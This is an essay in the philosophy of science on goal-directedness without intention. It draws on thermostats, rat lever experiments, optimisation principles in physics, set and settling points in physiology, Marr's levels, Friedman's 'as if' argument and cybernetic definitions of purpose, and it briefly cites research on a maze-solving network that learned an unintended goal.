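# Goal-directedness without intention: regulation, optimisation principles and constitutive models

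## What it means to have a goal, an intention and a representation

A system is goal-directed if it tends to move toward some outcome, or to stay near it, and adjusts when something gets in the way. Biologists apply the term to bacteria and growing embryos, engineers to control devices, psychologists to animals, and computer scientists to trained neural networks. Few of them believe that an embryo or a control device intends anything. So either "goal-directed" has a literal meaning that doesn't require intention, or much of this science relies on a figure of speech.

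Scientists have long been wary of this vocabulary. Teleology, which means explaining a thing by the end it serves, was central to Aristotle's account of nature, and Descartes and his contemporaries tried to replace it with mechanism. Darwin later showed how living things could come to look designed without a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats the biologist Ernst Mayr's list of standing objections: talk of goals seems to bring in a special life force, to let the future cause the present, to clash with mechanical explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none. Hardly anyone defends a life force now, but the worries about the future and about minds remain, and biologists still ask what hearts and claws are for despite them.

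### Four cases

A doorstop holds a door open. Someone who calls that its goal means only that a person put it there for that purpose. If someone kicks the doorstop aside, it stays where it lands and the door swings shut. Tugby makes the same point in *Teleology* (2024) about coat pegs and fridge magnets, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to have goals.

A function is what a thing or a part is for, and it's easy to confuse with a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton keep the light around them roughly constant by moving up and down during the day. Constant light looks like the goal, since an experimenter can steer them with a lamp. But the function is a benefit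 that goes along with the light, probably safety from predators.

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms. When it bends far enough, it breaks a circuit and the heating goes off. The room cools, the strip straightens, and the heating comes back on. People who call this goal-directed mean that the room stays near 20 degrees whether the night is mild or freezing, without anybody touching the controls. The mechanism is called negative feedback. The thermostat responds to the temperature by switching the heating on or off, which changes the temperature in turn, and the response works against any departure from the setting. The goal, if there is one, belongs to the whole arrangement rather than to the strip, whose function is to gauge the temperature.

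Psychologists call a hungry rat's lever press "goal-directed" only if the rat presses because it remembers the food pellet the lever produces and values it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a test for this. After training, the experimenter gives the rat pellets away from the lever and then makes it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, so that it comes to dislike the pellets. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing now produces nothing, so it can't learn during the test that pressing earns something it dislikes. If it presses less anyway, it must be drawing on what it already knows about what the lever produces. If it presses as much as before, though it would refuse a pellet if offered one, it is acting from habit, which means that the lever or the chamber triggers the press and the pellet plays no part.

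The method also works without illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), briefly trained mice drank their fill of one flavour for 45 minutes, then pressed less if it was the flavour they had been working for than if it was another. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (2013) describes a companion test that leaves the reward attractive but breaks its link with the action. The animal gets the food whether or not it presses, so it will press less if it keeps track of what its presses do.

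Goal-directed and habitual presses look much alike before the test, which makes it hard to infer goals from behaviour. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press during a 30-second tone. When about half the tones brought any food, the rats were still pressing for the pellet after 66 sessions and roughly a thousand rewarded presses. A later experiment compared rats that had earned food in half the tones with rats that had earned it in every tone, keeping the number of rewarded presses equal. Only the rats that had earned food in every tone formed a habit.

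This sense of the word is narrower than the one Mayr and the philosophers of biology used. As Okasha points out, they count an insect flying toward a light as goal-directed. Someone who studies animal minds, however, may cite the same insect as an example of mere instinct, in contrast to a rat working its way out of a maze.

The remaining case is a program, a neural network described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, and during training they always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they then put it somewhere else, the network ignored it and went to the corner. Calling the network goal-directed means that it reaches a certain kind of place in mazes that are new to it, so it can't be replaying a fixed route. Its makers intended that place to be wherever the cheese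 was, but its behaviour suggests the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the inside of a network with the same tendency and found several goals, which guided its behaviour in different circumstances. The network represented these goals redundantly, in many places.

### Intention, intentionality and representation

An intention is a mental state of being set on doing something. A person who wedges a doorstop under a door, for example, intends to keep it open. Intentionality is a much broader notion, despite the similar name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to stand for them. The belief that the door is open has intentionality, and so do the fear that it will slam and the intention to keep it open.

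A state can be about something that doesn't exist, as when people admire Sherlock Holmes. In the test with the disliked pellets, no pellets are delivered, so if something in the rat's head is about the pellet its press would earn, it is about a pellet that will never arrive. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that all mental states are about something in this way and that nothing else is. If he was right, no state of a thermostat can be about anything unless the thermostat has a mind.

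A representation is an internal state that stands for something else, guides behaviour by doing so, and can be wrong. It need not be conscious. Okasha notes that cognitive scientists routinely attribute unconscious representations to organisms and their subsystems. The condition that a representation can be wrong is the hardest to explain. If the afternoon sun falls on a thermostat in a cold room, the strip bends and cuts the heating. The physics is the same whether we say the strip misrepresented the room's temperature or responded correctly to its own. To call the result an error, we have to add that the strip is *supposed* to gauge the room, which is a claim about its function. Some philosophers accept this and treat a misrepresentation as a sign that fails to perform its function, an approach that Garson sets out in *Function and Teleology* (2008). They can't then explain function in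 terms of representation, because the explanation would be circular.

What a state represents also matters. The bend of the strip stands, at most, for how warm the room is. A represented goal is a state that stands for how things are to be. The rat's memory of a pellet it wants is a good candidate. In a more contentious example, which Tugby discusses, the philosopher Frederick Adams proposes that the position of the thermostat's dial represents the target temperature.

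### Three readings of "without intention"

The claim that a system has goals "without intention" might mean that it has no conscious plan, that nothing inside it represents the goal, or that it has no intentionality at all, so that none of its states is about anything.

An animal can have some of these without the others. A rat that stops pressing for a pellet it has come to dislike has, on the usual interpretation, a represented goal. The experiment doesn't show that the rat has a conscious plan, since it could pass every stage of the test without one. A rat pressing from habit has no represented goal, at least for that press. But it still hears the tone and finds the lever, and most people who think animals have minds would say that those states are about the tone and the lever. So it has intentionality without a represented goal, while the doorstop has neither.

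A system needs intentionality to represent a goal, because representing a goal is a case of being about something, and it needs to represent a goal to have a conscious plan for reaching it. But a system can have intentionality without representing a goal, and can represent a goal without having a conscious plan for reaching it.

The thermostat has no conscious plan, but opinions differ on whether it represents a goal. If Adams is right about the dial, it does. Tugby doubts it, because representing seems to require intentionality, and talk of intentionality in a thing without a mind looks to him like little more than metaphor. The maze program is a harder case. There is evidence that it contains represented goals, but no agreed account of what would make its internal activity about a corner in the sense that a thought is. Two people can therefore accept every fact about a thermostat and still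 disagree over whether it has goals "without intention", because one uses the phrase to deny a conscious plan and the other to deny aboutness altogether.

### The outcome that has not happened yet

If we say that a rat pressed a lever to get a pellet, we explain the press by something that comes after it, yet causes come before their effects. Garson describes this as the problem of backwards causation, in which explanations by purpose seem to let a later event account for an earlier one. The problem is harder when the later event never occurs, as when a salmon swims for a home stream that has dried up or a homing missile chases a decoy.

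Failure removes part of the problem. If the missile had a goal and missed, the hit can't have caused anything earlier, because there was no hit. Tugby concludes that claims about goals are at least partly about what a thing is like in the present. The remaining question is which present fact determines the goal, since behaviour that falls short of one outcome falls short of many. Tugby's example is his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with, and the crying alone doesn't settle which.

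The standard answer is that a present representation of the goal causes the behaviour. When someone exercises for the sake of health, the cause is their present thought of being healthy, together with other beliefs and desires, and not their future health. This handles both difficulties, since the thought exists before the exercise and its content determines what the exercise is for, even if the person falls ill anyway. The answer works well for the rat that has the pellet in mind.

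That explanation doesn't work for the rat pressing from habit, so its pressing needs another one. One old and still influential theory is that earlier pellets strengthened a link between the situation and the press, so past pellets explain today's press. Garson finds the same structure in explanations by natural selection, where things of a certain kind lasted or left copies because of some effect they had. Training did something similar to the maze program. But history can leave the goal undetermined, because in every training run reaching the cheese and reaching the corner were the same event. One could insist that the reward was for the cheese, but then the program's goal would be something it walks straight past.

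The gap between the present temperature and the setting causes the thermostat's behaviour at every step, and no future event is involved. That explains the behaviour, but it is less clear that it identifies a goal. If the boiler is broken and the room stays at 12 degrees all winter, something has to make it true that the thermostat was directed at 20. The dial setting could do this, but only if it represents the goal. Another candidate is what the thermostat *would* do if the boiler worked. Tugby shows that such conditionals are unreliable with the example of a dog that paws at a door to get out of a cave. When the door is opened, the dog may feel the cold and stay in, though leaving was its goal a moment earlier. A third candidate is what the maker wanted. That is surely right for a doorstop, whose purpose comes entirely from a person, but it is unreliable for machines that adjust their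 own behaviour. A weapon may home steadily on targets that its designer never intended, and the maze program's trip to the corner is a less dangerous example of the same problem. Tugby's own solution is that directedness is a basic feature of some properties, in the way that salt is disposed to dissolve even if it never gets wet. Anyone who adopts this solution has to accept teleology as a basic part of the world.

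### Five views, and where they part

Five views of what makes a system goal-directed dominate the literature:

- On the behavioural view, a system has a goal when it reaches or keeps the same outcome from different starting points and in spite of disturbances.
- On the representational view, it has a goal when an internal state stands for the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour.
- On the biological view, goals come from natural selection or from the way a living thing keeps itself going (biologists call end-directedness of this planless kind teleonomy).
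- On the view that draws on Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes any system that persists as a distinct thing as minimising a quantity called variational free energy, a system's goals are the states it tends to occupy.
- On the observer's view, a goal is part of a description that somebody finds useful, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

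Researchers disagree about which systems have goals. A marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl passes the simple behavioural tests, and Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), thinks it obvious that the marble has no goal, while others would say it has one. They also disagree about whether a thermostat, or anything else that regulates, must contain a model of what it regulates, and about whether the maze program is directed at the cheese, the corner, the reward or nothing in particular. Another disagreement is about whether having goals without intention makes a system an agent. Some of these disputes depend on whether a model of the system is regulatory, stating only what the behaviour conforms to, or constitutive, describing what the system is made of and how it works.

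## Two ways to read a model of the same system

A regulatory model describes only what a system's behaviour conforms to, so its terms need not refer to anything inside the system. In a constitutive model, the terms are also meant to refer to the parts, states or organisation that produce the behaviour. For example, "this room stays at 20 degrees" is a regulatory model. "This room has a controller that stores the number 20 and compares it with a sensor reading" is a constitutive model, and an electrician could refute it by inspecting the heating system, even if the room had always stayed at 20 degrees. The same equation can be either kind of model, depending on what the modeller claims about it.

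This wording is not standard. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, uses "regulative model" for an account of how organisms regulate changes in their own organisation. That account is constitutive in the sense just given, because it makes a claim about how organisms work. Other philosophers of biology use the terms constitutive regime and regulatory subsystem for parts of an organism. Jakob Hohwy comes closer to the usage here when he describes the free energy principle as a "regulatory principle" for theories of particular processes. A regulatory model can also fit a system that doesn't regulate anything.

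### Kant's rule for judging organisms

The terms come from a distinction that Kant applied to organisms in *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77 (1790). The claim that only a cause acting on intentions could have produced a tree is about the tree, and it needs proof. Kant thought people could not prove it, but he accepted a claim about people, that they can make sense of a tree only by thinking of such a cause.

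Trees raise the problem because their parts sustain one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains this using Kant's comparison of a tree with a watch. The wheels of a watch are there to turn the hands, just as the leaves of a tree are there to feed the trunk and roots. But the trunk and roots also feed the leaves, while no wheel in a watch makes or repairs another wheel. So a botanist has to ask what each part of a tree is for, as a watchmaker would about a watch, even though nobody assembled the tree.

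Kant answered that purposes are "not given to us by the object". We add them in thought, as a guide to studying the tree, rather than observing them in it. Kant thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered, but equally presumptuous to deny that a hidden mechanism in nature might be enough to produce one. A mind that, unlike ours, didn't have to work from general concepts down to particular cases might see how. The principle that organisms have purposes is therefore regulative, meaning that it binds every human being who studies organisms but leaves open what causes them.

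Philosophers still disagree about whether to stop there. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* distinguishes those who keep purpose as a research guide from those who want to show that it is a real feature of living things. It also repeats the common remark that Darwin turned out to be the Newton of the blade of grass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty within Kant's position. If we don't believe that anyone designed a tree, it is unclear what it means to regard the tree "as if" it were designed, or how it resembles a watch. Hannah Ginsborg replies that a tree can meet or fall short of a standard without anyone having designed it to. Andrea Gambarotto thinks the notion can't be rescued, because Kant never managed to separate teleology from intention.

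Like Kant's principle, a modern regulatory model does not specify the cause, but the two are otherwise different. Kant's principle is a guide for investigators, so no measurement of a tree could disprove it. The statement that a room stays at 20 degrees describes the room, and a thermometer reading of 15 refutes it. Kant also thought we need the idea of purpose in biology, whereas anyone who finds the wiring diagram can do without the regulatory model of the room.

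### What an optimisation principle states

An optimisation principle is a regulatory model in which a system behaves as if it were making some quantity as large or as small as possible. In Pierre de Fermat's classic example from 1662, light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, borrows an illustration from the physicist Richard Feynman. A lifeguard who wants to reach a swimmer quickly runs some way along the beach before diving in, because running is faster than swimming. Light travels more slowly in water than in air, so its quickest path from a lamp to a fish also bends at the surface, covering more distance in air than a straight line would.

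The principle yields an exact law. If α and β are the angles that the ray makes with a line perpendicular to the surface, in air and in water, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of light in each, then

sin α / sin β = v₁ / v₂

Light travels about 1.33 times as fast in air as in water, so a ray that strikes the pond at 45 degrees continues at about 32.

The lifeguard has a goal, but nobody supposes that the light does. Claude Clerselier, a defender of Descartes, immediately objected that Fermat's principle would attribute knowledge to nature. Three centuries later, Feynman asked how the light finds out which path is quickest, and whether it smells the neighbouring paths.

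Christiaan Huygens's 1678 wave theory gives a constitutive answer. Every point that the light reaches becomes the source of a new spherical wave, and the waves add up. Waves along neighbouring paths that take almost the same time arrive in step and reinforce one another, while elsewhere they arrive out of step and cancel. The wave spreads over the alternative paths, so they physically affect the result, but nothing in the light ranks them or picks one.

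This also shows why "least" is imprecise. Strictly, the time is stationary, meaning that a tiny shift in the path leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. If a lamp stands at one focus of a mirror shaped like the inside of an ellipse, every reflected route to the other focus takes the same time, so the light takes all of them and none is the quickest.

Mechanics has a more general principle of the same type. A thrown ball's action is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight, and the ball follows the path on which the action is stationary. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who proposed an early version of the principle in 1744, thought it worthy of the Supreme Being. Glick doubts that it is evidence of purpose. A stationary value need not be the best in any sense, and the calculation takes both the start and the end of the flight as given, so it doesn't show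 the ball striving to reach the end. If the ball had a goal, it would have to be a feature of the entire path, which isn't what people usually mean by a goal. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that the purposive reading failed for a more technical reason, which is that nobody could model it coherently in mathematics.

The principle is still important. Joseph-Louis Lagrange considered it a mere result of the laws of mechanics, but Max Planck ranked it above them, partly because it still held when Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's laws. Glick proposes that, like the conservation of energy, it explains by constraining what any mechanism of the right sort could do. It applies so widely because it doesn't depend on the details of the mechanism, which is also why we can't use it to identify the mechanism in a given system.

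### Two rooms at 20 degrees

A small calculation makes the point more exact. Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees, with time in hours, and let it be 10 degrees outside. Room A has a heater with a constant output and walls that leak:

dT/dt = 5 − 0.5(T − 10)

The heater alone would warm the room by 5 degrees an hour. The leak cools it by half a degree an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than outside. The two balance when T is 20. Collecting the terms gives the same equation in another form:

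dT/dt = −0.5(T − 20)

The room now looks as though it is heading for 20. Its temperature changes at a rate proportional to its distance from 20, moving downhill on the curve 0.25(T − 20)², whose slope is 0.5(T − 20). "Room A reduces its squared distance from 20" is a correct optimisation principle. If someone props the door open until the room cools to 12 and then shuts it, the room will be back at about 17 two hours later. But no part of the room stores the number 20, which is the outside temperature plus the ratio of the heater's output to the leak, 10 + 5/0.5.

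The rewriting is also easy. Whenever a single quantity's rate of change depends smoothly on its present value alone, a mathematician can construct a curve that the quantity moves down. Doing this for Room A adds no information to the original equation.

Room B has the same walls, but its heater output, u, can change:

dT/dt = u − 0.5(T − 10)

du/dt = g(20 − T)

The positive number g sets how fast the heater responds. The heater's output rises while the room is below 20, falls while the room is above 20, and stays constant only at 20, where the output must be 5 to balance the leak. So at rest the two rooms have the same temperature and the same heater output, and the regulatory model "this room sits where (T − 20)² is smallest" fits both.

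The two rooms respond differently when a window is left ajar and the leak coefficient doubles from 0.5 to 1. At first both cool at 5 degrees an hour, because each heater supplies 5 and each room now loses 10. Room A keeps cooling until it reaches 15, where the loss has dropped to 5. In Room B the heater's output rises to 10, enough to hold the room at 20 with the window open. If g is large, the temperature swings above and below 20 before settling. If the heater can't supply more than 8, the room settles at 18.

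Room B shows what biologists call homeostasis, which *Homeostasis in networks with multiple inputs* (2024) defines as approximately zero lasting error despite outside disturbance. Room A recovers from the open door, which changed only its temperature, but not from the open window, which changed one of the things that determine its resting temperature. An experimenter who only nudged each room's temperature would see both return to 20.

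An optimisation principle is testable only if it specifies in advance which changes will leave the target where it is. Room A now reduces its distance from 15, but if we choose that target only after reading the thermometer, the principle predicts nothing.

Some systems fall in between. Suppose Room C has a heater whose output is 25 − T, so it weakens as the room warms. Room C also rests at 20, and with the window open it rests at 17.5. Its temperature falls half as far as Room A's, although no part of it is set to 20. Resistance to disturbance comes in degrees, so a test of this kind will not always divide systems cleanly into two groups.

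The open window shows that something in Room B responds to the temperature and changes the heater. It doesn't show that Room B stores a target, even though the number 20 appears in its equation. A motor could open the heater valve at a steady 2 units an hour while warmth closes it at 0.1 units an hour for each degree. The valve would then obey du/dt = 2 − 0.1T = 0.1(20 − T). This is Room B's equation with g = 0.1, but the 20 is only the ratio of the two rates. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* (2023) describes an electronic circuit built on a similar principle, which stabilises a "set-point" that is unknown beforehand and inherent in the system.

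### Set points and settling points

Physiologists have long had a version of this dispute. A set point is a target value that a controller stores and compares with the current value. A settling point is a value at which opposing processes balance, without being stored anywhere. Room A's 20 is a settling point. Room B's 20 is a set point if a dial sets it, but the version of Room B with the valve resists disturbance just as firmly without a dial.

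In the usual textbook account, body temperature has a set point. Sensors in the brain and elsewhere send signals to a centre in the hypothalamus, which compares their combined reading with a target and triggers sweating or shivering. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, describes a rival account in which the body has several independent loops, each with its own nerve pathways and threshold, coordinated only through the temperature they all affect. Imeri compares body temperature to the position of a cane stuck loosely in the ground and pulled in different directions by ropes. The position depends on all the pulls together, and Imeri calls the resulting temperature a balance point.

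Both accounts explain much of the same behaviour. A cold person's skin vessels narrow before the person shivers, either because the centre first triggers the response that uses less energy, or because that response has a threshold closer to normal temperature. A feverish patient shivers under a blanket while already hot, either because the illness has raised the target, or because it has shifted the thresholds and the balance point has moved up with them. On both accounts, "The body is defending 39 degrees" is a good regulatory model of that patient. To choose between the accounts, a physiologist would need to know whether one error signal drives all the responses or whether one threshold can move without the others.

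One can reject the central target without rejecting all targets. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) warns that the term "set point" is misleading if it suggests a single fixed value, but allows that each threshold, such as the temperature at which sweating starts, can count as a set point for its own response.

For body fat, the rival explanation really is as passive as Room A. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, calculate that an average western European man of 45 uses about 5,180 megajoules of energy in a year and gains half a kilogram, so he eats only 0.27 per cent more energy than he uses. This close match is weak evidence for the very precise controller that people often infer from it. Room A's heat gain matches its heat loss exactly when its temperature is steady, and Room A has no controller.

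Better evidence comes from disturbing the system. Dieters tend to regain the weight they lost, and while they are dieting their bodies burn less energy, so they lose less weight than they would if expenditure stayed fixed. In 1994 researchers discovered leptin, a hormone from fat cells that acts on the brain. People with a broken leptin gene eat enormous amounts and become obese. These findings are consistent with a set point in the brain.

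The rise in obesity since the 1980s doesn't fit the set point model. Speakman and colleagues point out that people also gain weight after marrying, or after moving from Asia to western countries. A set point that shifted each time could explain these gains, but it would hardly be fixed. Most obese people also have plenty of leptin, and injecting more has much less effect than the model predicts.

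In the settling-point model, a heavier body uses more energy, so someone who starts to eat more will gain weight until their energy use matches their intake. Food corresponds to Room A's heater. The model easily explains the effects of surroundings but does not easily explain the genetic and hormonal findings. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (2018) found no consensus on whether to prefer one of these models or a third that combines them, in which the body controls its weight only above an upper limit or below a lower one.

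### What a principle leaves open

An optimisation principle can specify a goal that the system doesn't represent. It defines an outcome and what counts as nearer to it or further away, but the outcome may appear only in the modeller's equation. Whether the system represents the goal affects what can be wrong when a prediction fails. If Room A sits at 15, the statement that it stays at 20 is false, but there is no error in the room. A room with its dial at 20 and a sensor that reads five degrees too high will also sit at 15, but its sensor reading, like that of the thermostat in the afternoon sun, is at least a candidate for an internal error.

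People who move from saying a system "behaves as if it were minimising the distance from 20" to saying it "is trying to get to 20" often add three constitutive claims without noticing, each of which needs its own evidence: that the system stores a target, compares the target with the present state, and searches through options.

The obvious test for a stored target is to alter the part that supposedly stores it and see whether the resting temperature changes to match. Passing this test is necessary but may not be enough. Speeding up the motor on Room B's valve from 2 to 2.2 moves the resting temperature from 20 to 22, just as turning a dial would, but it's debatable whether a motor's speed stores a temperature. The experimenter also can't infer a stored target from stability. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* (2024) notes how easily that inference leads to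 postulating many devices. If the body keeps its salt balance and blood oxygen within bounds, one can postulate an "osmostat" and an "oxistat", and even a "psychostat" for equanimity. The paper calls such devices metaphorical constructs.

A comparison requires a signal that tracks the difference between the dial setting and the room temperature. If both rise by three degrees, the signal should stay the same, and cutting the signal should stop the correction. The valve contains no such signal, because the opening and closing happen at the same time and the valve moves by the difference between them.

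Evidence of search would be traces of options that the system evaluated but didn't take. For example, a chess program that looks ahead stores positions that never appear on the board. Neither room has anything like this, and neither does a thermostat with a dial. The thermostat shows that a system can store a target and compare it with the current state without choosing among actions.

### Marr's levels and "as if" maximising

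Cognitive scientists often approach these questions with a scheme from David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr held that a full explanation of an information-processing device has three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps between them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds, and addition is the right operation because, among other things, the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the goods go through. Two registers that both add may still differ in whether they use decimal or binary digits, and in whether they are built from gears or a chip.

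Marr's computational level resembles a regulatory model in leaving the steps and the parts open, but it also makes a modest constitutive claim, since saying that a register adds implies that its states stand for numbers. Nobody need make that claim about Room A. Some researchers use "computational level" more loosely, for any statement of the problem that an organism's behaviour solves, and in that sense it closely resembles a regulatory model. Confusing the two uses risks turning a description of a problem into a claim that something inside the organism is computing the answer.

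Economists explicitly refused that claim. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they were calculating how to maximise their profits, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if working out the geometry. He added that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each were seeking the most sunlight. On this view, the theory should be judged by its predictions, and how firms actually make decisions doesn't matter. Friedman expected the predictions to hold because firms that stray too far from maximum profit tend to go out of business.

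That reason has much the same limits as Room A. Suppose a firm sets its prices by adding a fixed percentage to its costs, and in its usual market this happens to give the most profitable price. The firm will survive competition, and the "as if" model will fit it perfectly. If a new tax changes the most profitable percentage, a firm that calculates its best price will adjust at once, while this one will keep its old percentage until losses force a change. An economist who wants to predict what happens in the months after the tax needs to know how the managers actually decide.

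Behavioural ecologists reason about animals in a similar way, with natural selection in place of competition between firms. *Fatness and fitness* (2016) uses a general evolutionary model to work out how much fat an animal should carry. In many such models the best strategy has a critical level of reserves, below which the animal should try to gain more. This level can vary with the season, and a richer food supply can raise or lower it depending on the details, so the animal should behave as though it had a set point that adjusts to conditions. The biologist does the maximising on paper, and selection may have done something similar over many generations. An animal could follow the strategy using only a hunger signal that strengthens as its fat runs low. The model would fit the animal's feeding equally well whether or not its brain also stores the critical level, so physiologists would have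 to settle that question.

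## Goals as a pattern in behaviour

On the behavioural view, whether a system has a goal depends only on the pattern of its behaviour. If an animal eats more whenever its fat runs low, a biologist can say that it has a goal without knowing whether its brain stores a critical fat level. Anyone can apply the same test to machines, microbes and people by watching the system, or by interfering with it and watching what happens.

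von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, repeats an example from the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. A rat learns to run through a maze to a box of food. If the experimenter then floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance, it swims to the box. Swimming and running use different movements, so a record of the rat's earlier movements gives no reason to expect this. Someone who had described the rat as heading for the food would have predicted it.

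### Purpose as control by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the view of goals as a pattern in behaviour its modern form. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

The essay distinguishes two ways of studying an object. A behavioural study examines how the changes an object makes in its surroundings depend on what happens to it, and ignores its structure. A "functional" study examines the structure. This distinction is close to the one between regulatory and constitutive models, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues treat purpose as part of the behavioural study.

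"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour in steps. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy itself, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as a torpedo does when it hits a ship. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal guide the object along the way. Some feedback behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba follows a source to wherever it is now, without predicting its movement, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be.

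The essay admits that the words "may be interpreted" are vague. It defends them by arguing that purpose in people is a physiological fact, since someone who lifts a glass chooses to drink rather than to contract certain muscles. But this argument relies on our awareness of acting voluntarily, which a purely behavioural study leaves out.

Many machines do not behave in a goal-directed way. A clock is designed for a purpose, but it does not move toward a final condition. A gun can fire at random, so its behaviour need not be directed at a goal. A target-seeking torpedo is goal-directed because its error, the gap between its present position and the final condition, controls its steering. Rosenblueth and colleagues propose using "teleological" only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

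An observer can detect feedback from the outside by moving the target and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A torpedo turns when the ship turns. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for the snake to correct by sight, so the snake will miss if the frog jumps aside. The essay lists the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but contradicts this by suggesting that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback, perhaps because the snake has to see the frog before it strikes.

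Feedback can also go wrong. Suppose that a hand is 10 centimetres to the left of where it should be, and that each correction is k times the current error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error

Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres to the left of its target, and each correction moves it towards the target by k times the remaining error. If k is 0.5, the error halves each time. If k is 2.5, the hand moves 25 centimetres to the right and ends up 15 centimetres too far over, and the next correction leaves it 22.5 centimetres too far to the left. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something very similar in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient never reaches the goal, yet the error still controls every movement. Their account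 therefore defines purpose by how the behaviour depends on the error, not by whether it succeeds.

Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed that some systems with ordinary causes correct their errors and others don't. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that talk of purpose was superfluous, since ordinary causes explain everything a torpedo does. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already granted that ordinary causes are enough, and Taylor's objection doesn't remove the difference between the two kinds of system.

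### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later looked for general marks of goal-directed behaviour, so that its definition wouldn't depend on one kind of mechanism. Two marks became standard, persistence and plasticity. Behaviour is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. It is plastic if the system can reach the outcome by different routes or from different starting points. One of Nagel's examples was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and both rates change after a long drink or heavy sweating, which restores the level.

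Nagel had considered defining goals by intentions instead. Okasha recounts that Nagel decided this definition could not cover a tadpole turning into a frog, because nothing in the tadpole's genetic material is much like a desire or a belief. Nagel also argued that people recognise goal-directed processes by watching them, without seeing any program inside. Okasha finds the first argument strong. He finds the second weak because it confuses how we recognise something, such as measles by its rash, with what makes it that thing, which for measles is the virus.

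The two marks are also easy to satisfy. A ball in a bowl, a thermostat and a pendulum all have both. Nagel accepted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, which would make the term useless. He therefore added the condition that the variables be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment.

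A pendulum seems to fail the requirement that the two variables be independent, because its angle fixes the force that pulls it back. For a bob of mass m at an angle θ from the vertical, the force along its path is mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-kilogram bob at 30 degrees, this is 4.9 newtons. A ball in a bowl fails in the same way, because the slope at each point fixes the force. With a thermostat, a room at 15 degrees is compatible with the heater being on or off, and the temperature controls the heater only because somebody wired them together. Nagel makes this point about the governor of a steam engine, a pair of weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam supply. If an engineer unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

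Bedau shows how hard it is to define the kind of independence that seems to separate a thermostat from a ball. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because the local temperature changes the length of the band. If the system must have two independent forces that restore equilibrium, a steel bob swinging above a magnet still qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the bob, but it also excludes the system that regulates water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level rather than to each other. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbances excludes every system that works properly, because the forces must match a disturbance to compensate for it.

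Nagel's final version allows for this by ignoring the match that the system's own organisation produces. The governor passes, since the match disappears when someone takes the engine apart. But Bedau points out that smashing the bowl also breaks the connection between the marble's position and the force that returns it, so the marble passes too. Asking whether the same parts could have worked the other way doesn't separate the marble from real regulators either, because a thermostat with its switch fitted backwards heats a room that is already hot, and a marble rolls off a bowl that is upside down.

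Bedau concludes that a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl has no goal, because its return does nobody any good. He also imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. This marble rolls exactly as the first one did, but it belongs to a goal-directed system, so the difference can't lie in how it moves. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that the animal is the system with the goal, and that the animal's behaviour is different, since it stays upright on uneven ground.

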